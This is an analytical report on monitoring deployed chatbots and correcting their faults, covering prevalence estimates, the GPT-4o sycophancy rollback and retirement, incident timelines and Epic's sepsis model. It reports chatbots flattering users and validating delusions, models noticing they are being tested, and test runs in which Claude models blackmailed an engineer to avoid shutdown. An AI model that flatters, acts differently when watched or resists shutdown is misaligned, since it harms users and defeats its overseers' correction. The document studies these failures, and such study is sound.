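| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly users | 1.2 million of 800 million |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | Conversations | 76,000 of 100 million |
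| Severe user vulnerability (Sharma and colleagues) | About 0.3% | Conversations | 300,000 of 100 million |

Sharma and colleagues assumed that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. This figure is not Claude's actual traffic, and Claude's rates may not hold for a chatbot with different users.

The figures of 0.07% and 0.076% are similar but not comparable, because OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users and the 0.076% is a share of conversations. A user with thirty conversations a week has thirty chances to enter OpenAI's count. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of messages. None of these figures shows how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the users OpenAI counted would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have received useful help from it.

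A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same people show heightened attachment every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem. If different people show it each week, the yearly share is 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), which would suggest a brief experience that many people have. OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time to tell these cases apart.

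Rare conditions are also hard to count because even a good classifier can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else will flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A provider that counted these flags would estimate the share at 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%. It could correct the estimate if it knew the false-alarm rate, but that rate is hard to measure. If staff checked by hand the classifier's results for 1,000 users without these signs, there would be a 37% chance that they found no false alarms.

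OpenAI says that it must accept some false alarms, that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. If a provider changes its model and its classifier together, a fall in the measured rate could come from either. The provider could find out which by running the new classifier on old conversations, if it has kept them.

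Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions. For beliefs, "severe" included cases where Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for personal decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

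"Potential" means that a conversation could lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and signs in 0.018% that users had taken an action out of line with their own values. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to mention it.

The validation was fairly lenient. The larger model's ratings came within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. So the study supports the broad pattern better than the exact rate of one in 1,300.

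The same study found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The comparison used only conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps conversations for a limited period. The change could therefore come from the models, the users, or which conversations people chose to rate.

### Surveys, incident reports and audits

To learn what happened after a conversation, a provider usually has to ask the user. The four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier combined questionnaires with records of use. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare each person's answers across interviews. Such comparisons could show whether heavy users become lonelier or more confident over a year. But people who have stopped using Claude are less likely to take part.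 Practitioners at US government workshops also warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026).

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many products, so they can reveal a problem that no single provider has noticed. The OECD, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run such databases. According to Rao and colleagues, each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and practitioners complain that coverage depends heavily on the news. The databases also don't show how common a fault is, because forty reports might come from a very rare fault in a popular chatbot or a frequent one in a small product.

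Collections of cases can still show how a harm develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 sets of chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). After a chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship, conversations tended to continue for much longer. Because all 19 cases involved reported harm, they can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

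*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people. Loss of insight, roughly the inability to recognise that one is ill, appeared in 22% of the first-hand reports and 60% of the second-hand ones. The people worst affected may therefore be the least likely to report the harm, and those who live alone may have nobody to report it for them. Among the 64 cases that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, long enough for ChatGPT's default model to change several times.

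Outside auditors can check a provider's claims, but they often have little information. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that a company's own staff can inspect the model and its training data, while regulators and trusted auditors can usually inspect only part of this. Independent researchers can usually only ask the system questions and study its answers. But outsiders and ordinary users often notice failures that never appear in a company's controlled tests.

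In 2026, Anthropic tried giving outsiders more access. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations. They chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but saw only aggregated results. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

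The pilot was slow by the standards of an AI company. The partnerships began in February, the conversations were from April and May, and the first results appeared in August. The researchers had tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some of the questions produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's real traffic. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

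Better access would not settle every dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

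| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffend | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

The labels mean the same in both groups, yet people in group A who won't reoffend are three times as likely as their counterparts in group B to get the worse label. An auditor has to decide which kind of error matters more, and further monitoring cannot determine the answer.

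### What practitioners find missing

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the findings into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Most questions of fit belong under human factors or large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this category.

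Participants thought too little research had looked at feedback loops between people and AI systems. One asked how to record "interpretive drift", meaning the way using the system changes users' behaviour. The theory of performative prediction describes this difficulty. If a tutoring program's logs show that pupils ask for complete answers less often than in September, the pupils may have learned to work things out or discovered how to get the answer in three smaller requests.

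Logs also contain little evidence of who users are or what they intend. A pupil who asks for a worked solution may be checking their homework or copying the answer. One participant pointed out that the stakes change if the user is a child or a doctor.

Some measures are meaningless without long-term tracking, which requires extra records and conflicts with privacy. Each Clio study draws a fresh random sample, which makes it harder to identify anyone but prevents researchers from following the same people from one study to the next. Deleting old conversations also protects users, but it removes the evidence of how they behaved before a new version was released.

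The report found no settled way to measure whether a system's large-scale impacts benefit people. To keep the task manageable, it also excludes broader social indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI from its scope. A change in national reading scores would be out of scope, even if tutoring programs had caused the change.

This is mostly practitioners' opinion. The organisers invited the participants to two of the three workshops and worked from notes rather than recordings. The number of comments on a subject reflects what the participants had in mind and is a weak guide to how serious a problem is. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before OpenAI's estimates and the study of disempowerment came out. But the report is good evidence that people whose job is to monitor AI do not think they can see these effects yet.

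### Who and what the logs leave out

People who stop using a product also stop supplying data, which can make the product look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 pupils rate a tutoring program out of five. The 600 it suits give it 4.5 and the other 400 give it 2, so the average is 3.5. If those 400 then stop using it, the next month's average is 4.5, though the program hasn't changed. The provider can see that it has lost 400 pupils, but not whether they left because the program was slow, their course ended or they found a better program.

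Some of the people an AI system affects never use it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs about other people's thoughts and feelings. It called some partners and relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic", and some users sent them messages that Claude had written. The recipients appear in the logs only as the users described them. Similarly, a welfare caseworker may be happy with a tool that saves ten minutes per file, while a claimant who loses a benefit because of a bad summary cannot rate the tool.

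The Clio studies described above also leave out Anthropic's business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, so they would not cover a tutoring program built on Claude. Even if they did, a school using the program would have to find for itself any misfit specific to that school, because Clio drops small clusters and treats anything that identifies a small organisation as private.

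Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't observe what people do outside the chat, so it also misses people who could have used the product but didn't. In the Maryland trial, for example, the logs would have contained nothing about the students who never opened the course assistant, though their grades may have suffered too.

For open-weight models, it is possible that nobody has the logs. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A legal duty to monitor would not give the original developer access to conversations on other people's machines. User surveys and studies of institutions don't depend on the provider's records, so they can still cover these models.

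Other harms are too small to notice in any one person. Paeth and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, ask how an incident database could record a harm spread across thousands of people and perhaps invisible in each of them. Suppose a tutoring program sets each of ten million pupils back two days of learning a year. No parent or teacher would notice or report it, but the total loss would be 20 million days, or more than 100,000 school years. More logs would not reveal the loss either, because pupils who learn slightly less send much the same messages. Researchers would have to compare exam results in many schools with and without the program.

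### Why better tests before release are not enough

Developers could look for more of these problems before release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and 183 later sources, most of them independent, for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' coverage was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Independent evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but couldn't report with authority on matters such as the origin of training data or the labour of content moderators. Developers told the researchers in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

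This study covered what developers publish, and some may test more than they disclose. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. That limit is reasonable for a study of base models, but the NIST report has a similar one, so two of the widest reviews of the field leave out many of the effects that take longest to appear.

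More thorough tests would still differ from live use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5's responses to distress in 2025, it compared the new version with the old one on sets of difficult conversations and also estimated how responses changed in live traffic. The reductions in the first column below are calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published.

| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory responses, test | Estimated fall, live use |
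| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 89% (from 73% to 8% of responses) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | About 80% |

The tests correctly showed that the new version was better, but for two of the three subjects they showed a larger improvement than OpenAI later estimated in live use. There was no reason to expect the figures to match, since OpenAI had deliberately chosen test conversations that were likely to go wrong. The live figures are also estimates, and both sets of figures depend on OpenAI's definition of a good response. Clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

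Models have also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

Developers can make a test more realistic by replaying past conversations. They give the new model the messages that people sent to an earlier version and compare the replies. This preserves the users' own wording and the real mix of topics without exposing anyone to an untested model. OpenAI has run a similar test using a set of long, difficult conversations based on real-world scenarios.

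When a developer replays a recorded conversation with a new model, the user cannot react to the new replies. Suppose the old model agreed with a user's false belief in its third reply, and the new one disagrees. The user's next recorded message responds to the agreement, so the rest of the conversation no longer shows what that person would have done. The developer can restore the original history before each message and test one new reply at a time, but this doesn't show how the new model's replies would affect the user over a whole conversation. The developer could have a simulated user continue the conversation, as Williams and Carroll did in their experiments on manipulation, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembles real people.

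Replay also tests a new model only on requests that people made to the old one, and a more capable model may attract new users with new requests. A developer could use replay to check that a new tutoring program gives away fewer answers, but would still not know whether pupils would accept that or take their homework to another chatbot.

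## Corrections to consumer chatbots

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what went wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 in enough detail to date each step of the correction.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| 26 and 27 April | Staff watch early use and feedback, and by Sunday conclude that the model is misbehaving |
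| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The fault was easy to see, but staff worked out its cause only after they had begun the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that users complained right away. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so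 complaints arrived quickly.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score a reply for correctness, safety, users' approval and so on. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply averages 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply averages 0.72 and the honest one 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of ratings could therefore look harmless when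 tested separately, yet together make training favour the flattering reply. OpenAI did not give its real weights, and some of its changes concerned memory and fresher data, but it reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The tests required before release did not include one for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's offline tests, which use stored questions, therefore did not reveal the problem. The A/B test compared versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it favored much the same thing that the new training signal had rewarded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that test users preferred the update, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

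Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review.

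The testers were right about this update, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they have felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine. The episode therefore doesn't show how much weight their impressions deserve. It does show that high ratings are no reason to dismiss their concerns about a fault that raises ratings.

OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour or personality block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. That correction didn't depend on a public outcry, but the fault was of a kind that OpenAI's filters could already recognise.

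### The problem that remained

The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

Signs of a more serious problem had been appearing since March. Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

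In its May explanation, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how much people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. GPT-4o had been the default model for most of that year. Some former staff think the company could have acted sooner. In 2020, users of Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology, had become dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model at the time and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Use for personal advice may have grown as OpenAI describes, but Krueger's tests suggest that the company was responsible for some of the delay.

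Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But some of the crises lasted for weeks or months, so the two days of monitoring that exposed the flattery would have been too short to follow them.

The first repair was a new model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. It replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August, about five months after the emails, compared with five days for the April update. In September, OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models, whichever model the user had chosen. For people who stayed on GPT-4o, this repaired the scaffolding around the model. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better.

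### How quickly GPT-4o came back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle changes in advance.

Reports conflict about how quickly the model returned, mainly because they date different events. Just before noon Pacific time on Friday 8 August, about a day after the removal, Altman promised on Reddit to bring it back for Plus subscribers. Willison recorded the post six minutes later. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* and a Gizmodo article quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* (2025) both date the reversal to Sunday 10 August, when Altman posted about it again.

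Access to GPT-4o returned unevenly. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that Plus users regained the model over the weekend. But Dana's post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* (2025), says that it appeared for some accounts behind a "Show legacy models" option and disappeared again on 9 August, and that many Plus users never saw the option. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI put the model back in the standard menu for all paying users, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* confirms. OpenAI had promised the correction after one day but took five days to complete it, and free users were not included.

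Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since built what they liked into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

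*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates this at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how many people preferred the model, since only paying users had access to it and they had to select it themselves. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026 it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90.

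### The cost of correcting a misfit

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, when OpenAI retired it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people had adapted to it, including to traits that OpenAI considered faults. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and concluded that a model's technical successor is not necessarily an effective replacement for it in users' eyes. Some posts were about lost conversations and companionship, others about whether OpenAI had treated customers fairly. The controversy also included the September rerouting, which could switch people who had chosen GPT-4o to another model partway through a conversation.

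Attachment was only one reason for the protest. In a sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a relationship with the model in 27%. In 6% of posts, the writer both felt attached to GPT-4o and depended on it for practical tasks. Some people lost the model without warning after spending a lot of effort fitting their work around it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English posts about the switch, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and an English-speaking user who found that the new version reasoned worse.

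Researchers disagree about how to interpret these complaints. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, treats the movement as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. If people valued GPT-4o because it flattered them, their protest is partly a symptom of that fault. They may also, or instead, have valued it because it helped them write or kept them company on bad days, in which case removing it corrected one misfit but created another.

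These posts can't show how much the correction harmed users overall, because Wu's sample contains only people who used a protest hashtag and so leaves out anyone who was relieved by the change or got used to it in a week. To measure the harm, researchers would have had to follow a broad group of users through the switch and compare, for example, their loneliness and work before and after. Whatever such a study found, a warning in the first month would have harmed users much less than a withdrawal after 641 days.

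Those who wanted the old model back could not fully recover it. Some tried to build their own versions by training other models on GPT-4o's answers from the API. But Wu points out that the newest fixed version in the API dated from November 2024. OpenAI had also offered through the API the later version used in ChatGPT, but withdrew it four days after the February retirement.

The correction also had a downside for OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI then made its models warmer again. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". This looks a little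 like the developer's overshooting in the earlier illustration of delayed correction, though the two updates may have addressed different complaints.

### Corrections at other providers

Other providers have documented faults that took from hours to weeks to correct. The fastest correction involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 accidentally brought back old instructions. The chatbot began posting hateful replies, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the team's explanation that it found the cause by experimenting with the instructions to see which lines mattered. One of the lines at fault told Grok to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

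Less conspicuous faults took longer to correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how server bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August. By then, two more bugs had appeared, with different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

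Something similar happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made the tool worse for different users at different times, and Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One bug made Claude discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug passed human and automated code review, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

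| Fault | Released | First detected | Repaired | Time from release to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok: old instructions restored | 7 July 2025 | Morning of 8 July | Replies paused on 8 July; instructions removed by 12 July | 16 hours to the pause |
| Claude Code: prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | During an investigation already under way | 20 April | 4 days |
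| GPT-4o: flattering update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 28–29 April | 5 days |
| ChatGPT: removal of GPT-4o | 7 August 2025 | By 8 August | 12 August, for paying users | 5 days |
| o4-mini: more flagged content | Days before 6 June 2025 | By 6 June, by automated monitoring | Rollback announced 6 June | Under a week |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
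| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Over a week before the cause was confirmed | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude: errors in choosing words | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4–12 September | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | 4 September, everywhere by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after | 7 April | 34 days |
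| GPT-4o: validation of delusions and dependence | No single release | Emails in March 2025 | In stages, from 7 August to 3 October | About 5 to 7 months from the emails |

Every fault except the last began with an identifiable change that the provider could reverse or patch. Only the last correction took longer than the four months that GPT-5.1 spent in ChatGPT. These cases suggest that providers can usually correct a sudden fault while the affected version is still in service.

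But the record contains only faults that somebody noticed and a provider or journalist wrote about. Suppose chatbots had 100 serious faults in a year, half of them sudden and half gradual, and that people noticed 80% of the sudden ones and 10% of the gradual ones. The public would know of 40 sudden faults and five gradual ones, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that nearly nine faults in ten are sudden. The table would also omit any harm that nobody connected with a chatbot and any fault that a provider fixed quietly. It therefore can't show what share of faults providers correct, or how long a typical correction takes.

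### Whether a repair reaches beyond the fault

Several faults in the table came from attempts to fix something else. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning because long pauses made the program appear frozen, and users then found it less intelligent. It also told the model to keep its text short because a new version was wordy. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this instruction lowered performance on one test by 3%. The errors in choosing words appeared after Anthropic rewrote some code to fix an older bug and removed a temporary workaround that had been hiding a deeper fault.

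Another difficulty is that retraining may correct a model's behaviour only in situations like those used in the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4 with different kinds of training examples. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Developers measure text in tokens, which are fragments of words.

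| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves properly in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two repairs did equally well on these tests. But on a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did better overall than those trained on close copies of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such copies, showed the same weakness. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a narrow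 repair can be risky because it lowers the score on the test that would have revealed the problem but does little to fix it.

The team also found that some repairs generalise. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the test. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The team suspects that models learn more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action alone. But the experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models and invented dilemmas, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a repair for flattery would generalise.

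Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the choice of training data made a large difference, but it suggests that providers shouldn't assume a correction works in situations they haven't tested.

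The repairs to ChatGPT seem to have only partly worked. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation, and many of the reported crises had developed in long conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. Researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

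## Corrections in hospitals, welfare agencies and driverless taxis

OpenAI could return every ChatGPT user to an older model in about a day. Hospitals and welfare offices seldom change their software that quickly. Some of it still suits them badly after years in service, which is long enough for evidence of problems to emerge, so rapid replacement can't explain the poor fit. Either the institution is slow to change a system that others have shown to be faulty, or the people the system harms can't reach anyone who can change it.

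### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

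Researchers usually summarise such a model's accuracy as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so the same product did no better than chance in one place and fairly well in another.

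Epic released a second version in 2022 to answer criticisms of the first, including its reliance on antibiotic orders. The new version used a more flexible statistical method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. All four had used the first version for live alerts and kept it running silently after the switch, so both versions could be compared on the same patients.

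| Health system | AUROC, second version | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The first version's AUROC on these patients was 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The second version did better at every site and on every measure, and its results roughly matched or beat those Epic had reported from its own tests.

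The model still creates a lot of work for hospital staff. Of every 1,000 Michigan encounters in the analysis, about 41 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 14, the model would flag about 25 of those patients and about 160 patients without sepsis. It also recalculates each score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this reduces the total considerably, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

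The thresholds show how much the model's fit depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory could set the threshold at 37, but Michigan had to set it at 14 and would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at spotting people who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it on the ward, who are more common at large specialist hospitals such as Michigan's. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the study left them out. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught from 60% to about 42%, though a warning would have had little time to help these patients.

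One weakness of the study is that it counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. The model would then look more accurate because staff acted on its alerts, an effect similar to those described in the theory of performative prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is reassuring, but they didn't examine whether fewer patients died.

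The correction was also slow. Michigan's 2021 study covered less than 11 months of hospital stays but came out about 20 months after the last of them. Epic released its new version a year later. Michigan began using it in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers had published their criticism. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

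The first version had been in service for seven years, while the evidence took about three years and the repair four. The timing condition was met with years to spare. The delay was in uptake, the last step of the loop, and it was longest at hospitals whose own supplier offered a better version. Wong and colleagues don't say why so many hospitals kept the old version. Part of the reason may be that adjusting the new version to local patients takes data and staff time. A hospital that has never measured its alerts also has no particular reason to switch quickly.

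### Local checks after installation

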